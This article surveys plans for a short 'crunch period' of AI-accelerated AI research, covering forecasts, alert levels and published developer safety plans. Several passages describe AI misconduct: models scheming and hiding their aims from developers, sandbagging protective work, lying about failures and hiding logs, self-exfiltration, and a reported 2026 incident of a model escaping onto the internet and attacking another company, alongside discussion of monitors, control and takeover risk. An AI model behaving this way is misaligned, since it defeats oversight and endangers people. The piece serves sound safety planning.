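# Preparing for the short critical period before transformative AI

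## The crunch period and the case for preparing early

The crunch period, or "crunch time", is a stretch of months or a few years in which AI systems sharply speed up AI research and people have to make the main decisions about the safety of those systems. Many AI safety researchers expect such a period on the way to AI that could remake the world economy. The main reason to prepare early is that the period would be short. A company takes months to hire and vet a team, and governments take years to negotiate a treaty, so anyone who begins such work when the period starts may finish after the decisions have been made. Preparing is difficult because nobody has been through such a period or knows when it would start, and some critics doubt that early preparation can achieve much.

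### Terms

*Transformative AI* is AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. One example would be a system that outperformed the best human experts at every job people do on a computer, including virology and software engineering. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. GPT-5 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in August 2025, but later models have overtaken it. *Alignment* means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. If a model fails at a task, lies to the engineer about it and hides the logs, its developers have an alignment problem, and greater capability would make the problem worse.

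*AI research automation* means AI systems doing the work of the people who design and train AI systems. At a company that has automated much of its research, one AI system writes a change to the training code and another reviews it, with little involvement from engineers. The crunch period is the short period of rapid progress that may follow. Suppose a company automates most of its research in January and by December has made progress that would previously have taken ten years. The safety work that has to happen between building a useful research assistant and building a *superintelligence*, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything, may then have to fit into about a year.

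### From personal readiness to AI labour

In a 2021 blog post, Eli Tyre discussed the claim that nobody can tell, this far from transformative AI, which alignment work will turn out to be useful, and that researchers will do most of it in the last few years or months, when they know what the systems look like and can experiment on them. The people he had heard say this usually concluded that present research mainly serves to enable later research. Tyre argued that if the decisive work comes at the end, it is worth preparing anything that will make the people doing it more effective, including but not limited to research progress. He called this last period "final crunch time" to distinguish it from "crunch time", which was sometimes used for the whole century. Readers dropped the "final", and he later wished he had chosen another phrase.

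The first item on Tyre's list is access. Alignment researchers need to work at the cutting edge, in positions where their results can get into the systems that companies deploy. They also need to learn machine learning, and perhaps computer security, beforehand, because studying in the final months would take time away from research. Tyre expected new AI research tools to arrive monthly or faster, but most people use only the features that resemble their old tools. He suggested that someone work full-time on turning each new tool into a working routine and teaching it to the researchers. He wanted everyone to find out by trial how much rest makes them most productive, before the stakes are so high that they are tempted to work until extra hours do harm. He also wanted them to be steady enough to face a frightening situation without slipping into delusion, frenzy or depression. He had only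 guesses about how to cultivate that steadiness, including meditation.

Tyre labelled the post as brainstorming, and it offers no evidence that any of this works. The list is for individuals and small research groups, with people doing the work and using AI as a tool. It hardly mentions governments or company boards.

Ajeya Cotra's version, four years later, centres on AI labour. Cotra led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder, and now works at METR, which evaluates AI models. The podcast 80,000 Hours interviewed her at length on 20 October 2025 and published the interview the following February as *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (2026).

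### Cotra's argument

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their public statements on safety that they plan to rely increasingly on AI to make later AI safe. Cotra thinks this is less absurd than it sounds. When AI first automates AI research, the systems may not be very dangerous. The danger comes from the speed of what follows, because progress that people had expected to take ten, twenty or thirty years might arrive within a year or two, or even six months. But automating AI research also creates an enormous supply of research labour. By default, a company will use nearly all of it to build better AI. Society should want as much of it as possible to go into protection instead, and each generation of systems could then help people control and align the next.

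Everything else depends on alignment, because people need to be able to trust the AI's work. In computer security, AI systems that are good at finding flaws in a power grid's software could find them for defenders before attackers do. In biodefence, they could speed up the detection of new pathogens and the development of countermeasures. Cotra also hopes for AI that helps people bargain and reason together. As a precedent, she points out that cars made carjackings and drive-by shootings possible, but the police got cars too. The analogy's most important weakness is timing, since police forces could adopt cars slowly and Cotra concedes that this window would be especially narrow.

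Cotra thinks people should use AI for protective work as soon as it is any good at it. She singles out the crunch period because little time will be left by then, and because systems that excel at AI research can also repair gaps in AI's abilities. If earlier models had lagged in biodefence or moral philosophy, for example, a developer could use these systems to build a model that is good in that area.

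She also doesn't offer the plan as a substitute for slowing down. If there were a clear warning, she would stretch a one-year transition to ten years or more. She treats a pause as a matter of degree, measured by the share of the world's AI labour that goes into making AI more powerful, which can range from almost 100% down to zero. The rest goes to protective work in the meantime.

### When the plan fails

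For this plan to work, AI systems have to become good enough to transform safety research before they become uncontrollable, and people have to notice that the moment is coming. The time between those two points also has to last at least six months or a year, even with no drastic slowdown. If AI instead crosses some threshold of generality and becomes superintelligent within days or weeks, the plan is useless, and probably nobody would notice in time.

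The plan to redirect AI labour would also fail if AI's abilities arrived in an unlucky order. Cotra imagines AI that is excellent at AI research and poor at everything else. Perhaps it can only make the next models learn from fewer examples. A company would then have six months of clear warning but no labour it could redirect before the narrow systems found a design for a general superintelligence. She thinks a milder version is likely, in which AI is worse at tasks the further they are from machine learning and programming. Much alignment research resembles machine learning and should benefit early, but negotiation and policy design may not.

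Even in a good window, the systems might be misaligned and deliberately do the protective work badly, though Cotra is fairly optimistic that developers can get useful work out of early systems they do not fully trust. She thinks the most likely failure is that companies won't redirect much of their AI labour to protective work. None of them has said what share it would move, and competitors will be close behind. She suggests that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able researchers might put 100 of them, or 0.1%, on safety. That might still be more than the number of human safety staff the company had before.

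These failures affect preparation differently. A jump within days would leave no time to prepare, so only work already finished could help, and even that might not. If AI is useless outside AI research, human groundwork becomes more valuable because AI labour won't replace it. If companies are likely to balk under competitive pressure, the time to get a commitment from them is before that pressure peaks.

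### What cannot wait

Cotra's rule for choosing what to do now is to ask where AI systems during the crunch period will be at the greatest comparative disadvantage. Those systems will think faster and understand the situation better than anyone does today, but people can contribute in advance by starting on whatever inherently takes a long time to set up. For example, if the period lasts twelve months and a country needs two years to build a stockpile of protective equipment, it has to start a year before the period begins to finish by the end, and two years before to have the full stockpile throughout. Good advice from AI halfway through the period would come too late unless AI could also shorten the building time.

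Physical infrastructure is slow to build, and Cotra expects AI to be weak at this kind of work. Developers can train AI most easily on tasks where they can recognise success quickly. They can run code to see whether it works, and a reader can judge a white paper in minutes, but nobody can give such quick feedback on a year-long project with thousands of workers. So an AI system might design the right mask but be little help in getting billions of them made.

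Social consensus is slow for other reasons. Cotra thinks, for example, that the idea of a treaty between the US and China to slow AI progress and use computing power on shared problems needs to circulate for years before anyone in charge would think to try it. Even if AI drafted an excellent treaty, people from both governments would still have to meet, argue over it and ratify it.

Institutions are slow to adopt AI, and red tape holds back government departments more than firms. Cotra fears that regulators will fall far behind the industry they regulate in using AI. Her employer at the time had a similar problem. A grant there usually started with a junior employee and went through two to four layers of approval. Nobody would trust a junior employee to commit a billion dollars to one line of automated research, and Cotra did not know what process should replace the existing one. She hopes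 AI companies will gradually raise the share of AI labour that goes to safety, so that the final increase need not be huge.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, states the principle more generally, in reply to people who would leave every problem except alignment to an aligned superintelligence. The paper agrees that many problems can wait. Spending money today on searching for drug candidates by hand, for example, achieves little if AI will soon transform drug discovery. But some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group might seize power with moderately capable AI, and would then control the later systems as well. Some opportunities also disappear. The US and China might each agree now to share the gains from superintelligence, since a guaranteed 20% is worth more to them than a 20% chance of everything,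 but once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign. Politicians and chief executives tend to hold office for years, so the same people may be in charge throughout a short crunch period. People also learn slowly, and the paper compares a century of technical change in a decade to an ordinary century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

The paper also covers work that could make AI help available sooner. Gathering good data in a neglected field, or changing procurement rules so that civil servants can use the best models, might gain a few months, which is a lot in a twelve-month period.

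The lead-time rule's weakness is that it depends on forecasts of how long the period will last and what AI will be bad at. The second forecast may become outdated sooner than the first. A task that seemed to need a human in 2025 may take a model an afternoon by the time the task matters.

### December 2026

When Cotra gave the interview, she expected AI that beats the best experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. Many people now think the crunch period is close or has begun, largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to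 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, took no part in the assessment but reads it as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Sceptics include Naam (2026), who wrote *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* before METR's assessment came out.

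If the period is that close, the lead-time rule starts to reverse. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that with twelve months left, people should favour short-term work over anything with a long lead time. A two-year building programme that starts now may finish too late, while a plan or draft agreement takes weeks.

Preparation begins with estimating how long the period will last and agreeing on how to declare that it has begun, since people cannot act on a signal they are still arguing about. AI developers need plans and checklists for the period, and both they and governments need policies and commitments drafted in advance. Researchers can build alignment experiments that are ready to run as soon as a new model exists. Someone has to secure computing power, model access and money for safety work, and recruit and vet people who would join at short notice. Decision-makers need procedures for making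 high-stakes decisions within days, and laboratories, outside researchers and officials need channels for sharing information quickly. All of them should rehearse, because an untested procedure may fail the first time it is used. The few people who will carry most of the responsibility also need sleep, support and deputies who can take over.

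## Estimating the length of the window and declaring that it has begun

Estimating how long the crunch period will last requires defining its start and end. It starts when somebody can measure that AI is speeding up AI research. It ends when people can no longer correct or stop the most capable systems, or can't tell whether they need to. The usable window is shorter than the full period because people need time to notice the speed-up and decide how to respond. If the period lasts twelve months, and a company takes four months to notice and two to decide, it has six months left, which is the bare minimum for Cotra's plan to redirect AI labour.

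### Where the period starts and ends

When the window starts depends on what one measures. Anthropic gives a written definition in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. As Cotra summarises it, the company must see, or expect to see, capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of AI research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power, must also be a plausible cause.

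A company that declares the window open when its researchers' output doubles would do so well before one that waits for the overall pace of progress to double. Capabilities depend on training compute and on the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra calculates that if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace; she uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If both matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to rise by the square of that number, or four- to ninefold. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so sustaining the pace for several months takes even more labour, perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

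Nobody has an equally exact test for when the window ends. Forecasters use capability milestones instead. One is the "superhuman AI researcher" of Lifland and colleagues, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. People could lose the ability to steer before then if a misaligned system hid its behaviour well, or after then if monitoring and shutdown still worked. A cautious planner would assume the window ends at the earlier point. Waiting periods between one model and the next would delay that point.

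It can take a long time to notice that the window has begun. METR's team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, and published in November, but the faster progress it measured had begun in October 2025. AI probably accounted for less of that progress at first, so the true delay is shorter than a year. Experts were still slow to see it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

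### How fast progress could go after automation

Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought study what happens once AI does all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. Their answer depends mostly on *r*, a measure of how quickly returns to research diminish. The usual way to estimate *r*, given in Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. If *r* is 1.5, software quality doubles 1.5 times each time the total amount of research ever done doubles.

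The consequence for speed takes two steps. Because ideas get harder to find, each doubling of software needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it. But better software also means more or better AI researchers. If research effort grows in proportion to the software level, there is twice as much effort available for the next doubling. Dividing the first number by two gives the time:

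time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

When *r* is above 1, the multiplier is less than one and progress accelerates. When *r* is below 1, progress slows even though AI is doing all the work.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles eight times, a 256-fold improvement, and the first doubling takes two months. If efficiency had recently been tripling each year, the whole improvement equals about five years of software progress at the old pace, and the two-month doubling means that automation has made progress nearly four times as fast.

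| *r* | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Eighth doubling | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 12 days | about 8 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 27 days | about 11 months |
| 1 | equally long | 2 months | 16 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 16 months | about 56 months |

A fixed delay uses up the largest share of the window in the fast case. If people take three and a half months to notice and decide, the second doubling is nearly over at *r* = 1.5, and the remaining six take about four and a half months. At *r* = 0.7, the same delay leaves more than four years.

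In a 2025 Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden consider what happens once AI has automated AI research. They guess that there is about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. These are years of progress at the recent pace, from chips and software combined. The estimates come from a model in which *r* ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. That range includes both an explosion and a fizzle, so the probabilities are best read as careful guesses.

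The model also measures time from full automation, but the crunch period begins earlier, with the first measured speed-up. A complete estimate therefore adds the months between the two, plus the time taken by as many doublings as people can go through while still in control. Nobody knows how many doublings that is, and it might be zero.

### The compute objection

The main objection is that researchers need chips as well as ideas. An AI company might soon have a million automated researchers, but if they are all waiting for experiments on the same cluster, doubling software won't double research effort. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally, doubling labour while compute stays fixed raises effort by about 1.4 times. Progress then accelerates only if *r* is above 2, and the eight doublings that took 8 months at *r* = 1.5 take about 25 months.

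Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, address this objection and a related one, that training a new model from scratch takes months. They think workarounds could allow a runaway feedback loop anyway. One reason to agree is that better algorithms reduce the compute experiments need. If a given test needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many, and the old formula applies again. This works for tests on models of a fixed ability, but not if researchers can learn what they need only from experiments nearly as large as the latest training run, because the compute needed for those doesn't fall.

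The two sides disagree mostly about which kind of experiment matters, and the data don't settle it. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute, using figures from four AI companies. They found that labour could easily replace compute when they counted raw compute, but hardly at all when they counted how many near-frontier experiments the compute could run.

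Davidson's own post points out that some algorithms help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. Because companies have been scaling up their runs, past algorithmic progress looks greater than it would have been on fixed chips. In his invented example, a 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a gain of 3.3 times. Had the company trained the new algorithms with only the 10²⁵ operations it used in 2025, the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson thinks the correction is small, and asks companies to publish the figures that would show it. Measured as a growth rate, however, the gain in his example falls by about a quarter. The example doesn't establish the real size of the correction, but one that large would lower an *r* of 1.2 to 0.9, enough to turn a predicted explosion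 into a fizzle.

### Current forecasts

The November update by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is mostly about the months before full automation. They calculate that METR's findings imply AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. They then extrapolate in several ways to the superhuman AI researcher:

- A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027.
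- The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated points to late 2027.
- Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028.
- Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, has a median of February 2027. It becomes later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026.

These dates leave a window of between four and about twenty months from October 2026, when METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

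These forecasts have been unstable. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that companies would value above all their human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. The group hardly changed its dates in August. Three months later, the speed-up had reached a level that had less than a 4% chance under even the group's most aggressive forecast. A company that had planned its preparations around the August dates would have been late, so it is safer to base them on measurements.

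Naam thinks that forecasts like these greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks AI can complete 80% of the time. The lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. Real research is messier than a benchmark. This is a strong reason to distrust dates based on benchmark task lengths. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding, because AI could double the pace of research by doing many short tasks while people do the long ones.

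### Signals and false alarms

A speed-up in benchmark scores does not by itself show that AI is causing it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. That roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were still too weak to have caused the speed-up. An alarm that measured only the pace of progress would nearly have gone off then, more than two years too early.

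The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), suspects that METR has found a repeat of an earlier speedup. On the public index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did not speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. The frontier as a whole is not improving four times as fast as it once did, as one might expect if the two doublings were separate. Anthropic may just have reached large-scale reasoning training later. Outsiders can't test METR's attribution to AI against this explanation, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. Results from the next few months might help distinguish the two, since a new training method should produce one jump and then a straight line, while AI that is speeding up its own development should keep making the line steeper.

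Pretraining loss is another candidate signal. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

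Again there is an ordinary explanation. The commenter gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A backlog of human work, followed by larger training runs on compute the company already had, would produce the same bend. If this explains the bend, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up. Neither company has published enough to show what would have happened anyway.

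Loss can also miss a real speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's curve in December and calls loss an excellent research tool, but loss leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and solve science problems. Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z and therefore predicts ordinary text badly.

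The earliest signal may be how much AI speeds up engineers' work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer this measure for forecasting in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimate how long the speed-up minus one takes to double, then extrapolate. But people judge their own speed poorly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Companies could get better data by randomly assigning some tasks to be done without AI, though this would slow those tasks down.

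No single measure is good enough to justify declaring that the window has begun, and the familiar ones are becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. It makes sense to require two measures that would go wrong for different reasons, such as a capability index that includes unreleased models and a randomised test of engineers' speed.

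### Who may declare

The companies have the best data but also the strongest reasons to delay declaring that the window has begun. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. So even a numerical threshold written in advance leaves room for argument about the baseline, the cause and who decides. METR (2026) had found a similar weakness in May, when it concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim about automated research. METR criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had partly relied on, and thought the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

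Outside evaluators have less reason to delay, but they see only what a company shows them, and the public sees even less. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace of progress hasn't changed apart from a single jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Governments can compel disclosure, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand METR's unredacted report, but few officials could interpret it quickly.

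A sensible arrangement would let either the company or an evaluator with inside access raise the alert, but require both to agree before lowering it. The evaluator would need the right to announce the level even when the company redacts the evidence. METR came close to having this right at Anthropic, where it could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected them.

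### Alert levels

A late declaration usually does more harm than a false alarm, but a false alarm takes staff away from other work and may lead people to ignore the next one. If *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *L* the harm from failing to declare in time, declaring is worthwhile once the probability that the period has begun exceeds F/(F + L). If lateness is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10%. Waiting for certainty also becomes more harmful as the period goes on, because the doublings get faster. In the example with *r* = 1.5, the first four doublings take almost six months and the last four take little more than two.

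Different actions have different values of *F*. Measuring progress every month costs almost nothing, while halting a training run costs a great deal. The argument for graded levels is that it would be odd to start both at the same probability.

The World Health Organization had such a system in 2009, when a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared. Its six phases depended on how the virus spread, not on how severe the illness was. WHO went to phase 4 on 27 April and phase 5 two days later. In May, several governments asked it to take severity into account before going to phase 6, a full pandemic. WHO declared phase 6 on 11 June, and the illness turned out to be mild in most people. Some countries had vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about 6 million people. The independent committee that reviewed WHO's response, chaired by Harvey Fineberg,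 reported in 2011 that the phases were needlessly complex and that WHO had lacked a consistent measure of severity. In 2013 WHO adopted a simpler scheme and told countries to base their actions on their own risk assessments.

WHO had good reason not to wait, because vaccine takes months to make and, in the United States, the autumn wave peaked in late October, before most of the doses had arrived. The mistake was to use one number for both how far the virus had spread and how much harm it would do.

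An AI alert system could make the same mistake by treating speed as danger. Fast progress with well-understood models may be less dangerous than slower progress with models that deceive their developers. The levels below are illustrative and cover only speed, so an alert system would also need a separate rating based on alignment audits and incidents.

| Level | Evidence | Default action |
|---|---|---|
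| Watch | One measure rises clearly above its old trend | Measure monthly; give outside evaluators the internal data |
| Alert | Two independent measures agree, and AI is a plausible cause | Warn reserve staff; send draft policies to the people who would sign them |
| Crunch | AI has doubled overall progress, or evaluators expect it to within three months | Move staff and AI labour to safety work; notify governments |

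Based on public evidence, the industry was at least at the second level in December 2026, and Cotra's reading would put Anthropic at the third. Each level could expire after three months unless the company or the evaluator renews it with new data, to make it possible to step down without embarrassment if nostalgebraist and gw turn out to be right.

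## Published plans and checklists for AI developers

Once a company declares that the crunch period has begun, its staff need to know what to do. Four safety researchers published plans for AI developers between September 2024 and October 2025, and the companies also have their own safety frameworks. The researchers' plans are not binding. They differ most in how much delay they expect a company to accept, from almost none to ten years.

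### Bowman's checklist

The oldest plan is Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024). Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, listed what he thought the company, or one like it, would have to do for superhuman AI to go well. He assumed that AI able to replace people in all remote jobs would probably arrive this decade, if it was possible at all, and that much more capable systems could follow within months or a few years.

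Bowman divides the work into three chapters, based on what the company's best models can do. In the first, the models cannot yet replace remote workers, and the company prepares. In the second, they are about as good as human experts, and the company uses them for safety research, above all to learn how to align superhuman systems before it builds any. The third begins when the models are broadly superhuman. It contains no tasks, because Bowman thinks a company that has not solved the main safety problems by then is unlikely to recover from a major error.

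Most of the tasks are in the first chapter. Perhaps the top priority is to stay near the frontier, subject to safety constraints, because a company that falls behind loses most of its chance to contribute. The company also has to train AI systems that are trustworthy enough to do useful research, and to surround them with safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if they tried to cause it. Bowman wants the company to keep a few draft *safety cases*, which are reports giving evidence that a system is safe in particular circumstances, and to choose research projects by whether they would fill a gap in one of the drafts. Tests for dangerous abilities have to be ready before any model has those abilities, since a good test takes many attempts to develop. The company also has to prepare to pause, financially so that stopping doesn't ruin it, and technically so that it can stop quickly.

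Bowman also proposes a test for safety policies, named after Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who is sceptical of catastrophic risk. If another company adopted a well-written policy and put someone in charge who thinks the whole subject is nonsense, the policy would still keep that company safe, or at least make its failure obvious to everyone.

His own list would not pass, though he didn't write it as a policy. He expects the second chapter to begin gradually and ambiguously and perhaps to end abruptly, so a sceptical manager could keep treating it as still to come until it was over. The list is also vague about what to do when a safety check fails. Anthropic's alignment researchers described a procedure for that in 2025. They would audit a model several times during training and, at any sign of misalignment, look quickly for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. If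 the same failures kept recurring, they would change plans and explain as best they could why alignment didn't seem tractable.

### A plan with three months to spare

Marius Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) starts from harsher assumptions. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. He imagines a company telling him that it will build human-level AI by 2027 and will follow his plan, but won't accept a delay of more than three months. He assumes that alignment research produces no breakthroughs, governments sign no major treaties and nobody is willing to stop racing.

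Hobbhahn thinks the default outcome is catastrophic unless the company achieves two things. By the time an AI can replace a top researcher, the company must be able to protect the model's weights (the numbers it consists of) against most attacks by the best state hackers. If somebody steals the weights, or the model copies itself to outside computers, the company's other precautions may no longer apply. The company must also ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up research, perhaps tenfold, is not successfully *scheming*, which means pursuing its own aims while hiding them from its developers.

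Hobbhahn considers the measures in the first layer of the plan indispensable. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and he wants companies to keep that reasoning readable and honest, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses and makes high-stakes uses five times as expensive. He wants every company to have a full team building monitors that read the reasoning and watch the actions. If the reasoning stops being readable, the company would fall back on *control*, which means restricting a model so that it can do little harm even if it is scheming. He also wants much more research on scheming, such as a study of 100 million real responses. Security teams would get each new model about three months before its release so that they could use it to strengthen their defences.

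The second layer includes better alignment training, interpretability research, openness about plans and a culture in which people are welcome to point out safety flaws. One of his suggestions, specific to a short crunch period, is that researchers might stop running most experiments themselves and instead write a hundred project proposals for AI systems to carry out later. He says he hasn't thought this idea through.

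He also acknowledges that a company that refuses to wait more than three months may refuse to pay five times as much for readable reasoning, and that the plan doesn't specify how much risk the company should accept. The first commenter pointed out that the plan also assumes governments won't get involved. A plan that included them would specify who explains the risks to senior officials and what the trailing companies do if one company gets too far ahead to catch.

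### Clymer's imaginary company

Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) appeared the same month. Clymer writes for an invented developer called Magma, which is within a few months of the frontier and cares only about preventing AI systems, or a small group of people using them, from taking over. He expects AI to be able to automate AI research within three years and thinks vastly superhuman AI could plausibly follow within another year.

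Magma's priorities change when AI makes its software research three times as fast as it was with 2024 systems. Clymer calls the number "fairly arbitrary" and guesses that overall AI progress would then be about 1.5 times as fast. Until that point he gives Magma three rules:

- Scale up AI capabilities aggressively, and lose no more than about 5% of the possible speed to safety work.
- Spend most safety resources on preparing for later systems, not on the risks of current ones.
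- Within that preparation, concentrate on warning people about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and preparing extreme security.

The second rule is based on how much safety research could be done in the final months. If AI makes this research ten times as fast for eight months, Magma gets more than six years' worth. But Clymer thinks companies today would waste a lot of it, because few people have worked out how to tell whether an AI's safety research is any good.

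Like Cotra, he picks out the work that takes longest to set up. Security features built into chips take years, and so does cooperation with the government agencies that know how the best hackers break in. Unlike her, he puts protecting the rest of society low on the list, because AI strong enough to defend against dangerous systems could probably apply itself to that job. That is plausible for computer security, but much less so for Cotra's protective masks.

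After the threefold threshold, the advice is less detailed. If a long coordinated pause looks achievable, Magma should always choose it. If not, and Magma is still among the leaders, it should aim to hand its research over to AI systems at least as trustworthy as its own staff. If it is about to fall decisively behind, it should "self-destruct" by no longer improving its models and using its remaining resources for safety and for persuading governments to act. Clymer holds the last two rules only tentatively. One commenter guessed that if the leading company shut down and called on the others to stop, there was perhaps a 15% chance they would listen, and that everyone would ignore a trailing company that did the same. Another replied that a company needn't shut down to self-destruct, and that its money would still fund research and lobbying. Self-destructing without shutting down is easier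 to defend for a company in last place.

### Whether a cautious company should race

Clymer admits that the first rule sounds reckless, but he argues that better models bring Magma a great deal early on, including AI labour, investment, compute, influence and more convincing demonstrations of risk. He thinks following the rule does little harm at that stage, because early models are too weak to cause an extreme catastrophe and competitors wouldn't slow down if Magma did. In his view, the case for the rule weakens later, because each new model is more dangerous and a company with a few months left can't do much with extra investment.

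The case against the rule starts with three drawbacks of scaling that Clymer himself lists. Scaling puts pressure on competitors, makes a company's warnings less believable, and uses compute that safety researchers could have had. The pressure on competitors matters more than it seems when considering one company alone. If several cautious developers each conclude that slowing down would achieve nothing, they all reach the threshold sooner, while secure chips still take just as long to develop.

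Magma also has to notice when it crosses the threshold. Experts took months to recognise the acceleration at Anthropic, and a company going at full speed could be far past the threshold before it changed strategy. Anthropic has probably crossed it already. Lifland and colleagues calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up, above the 1.5 that Clymer associates with his threshold, though the lowest estimate is well below 1.5. If the 1.7 figure is right, Clymer's argument for scaling aggressively no longer applies to Anthropic, whatever its merits in January 2025.

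Dangerous abilities may also appear before the threshold. In July 2026 an OpenAI model found an unknown flaw in the company's code, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The incident was far from a takeover, but a company following Clymer's second rule would have given it low priority because it involved a current model.

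Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that a company work out how fast it can advance safely with its present procedures and commit to going no faster. The company may exceed that speed if keeping to it would mean falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. In a close race this exception could apply most of the time, but the company would at least have to calculate a safe speed and say publicly that it was exceeding it.

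### Planning by political will

Clymer's plan depends on whether anyone else is willing to slow down. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) uses that willingness to choose between plans. Plan A needs strong international cooperation, as would the US–China deal Daniel Kokotajlo proposed, and gives the world about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a company's leaders are mostly uninterested, and a small team does what it can with limited compute. In a fifth case, Plan E, there is almost no dedicated effort, and the main task is to create some political will.

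Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. He still recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, given how likely and how dangerous he thinks each case is. A company could benefit from preparing Plans A through D, because political will can change within days of a serious accident, and a team that has planned only for low political will might not know what to ask for when a government becomes willing to help.

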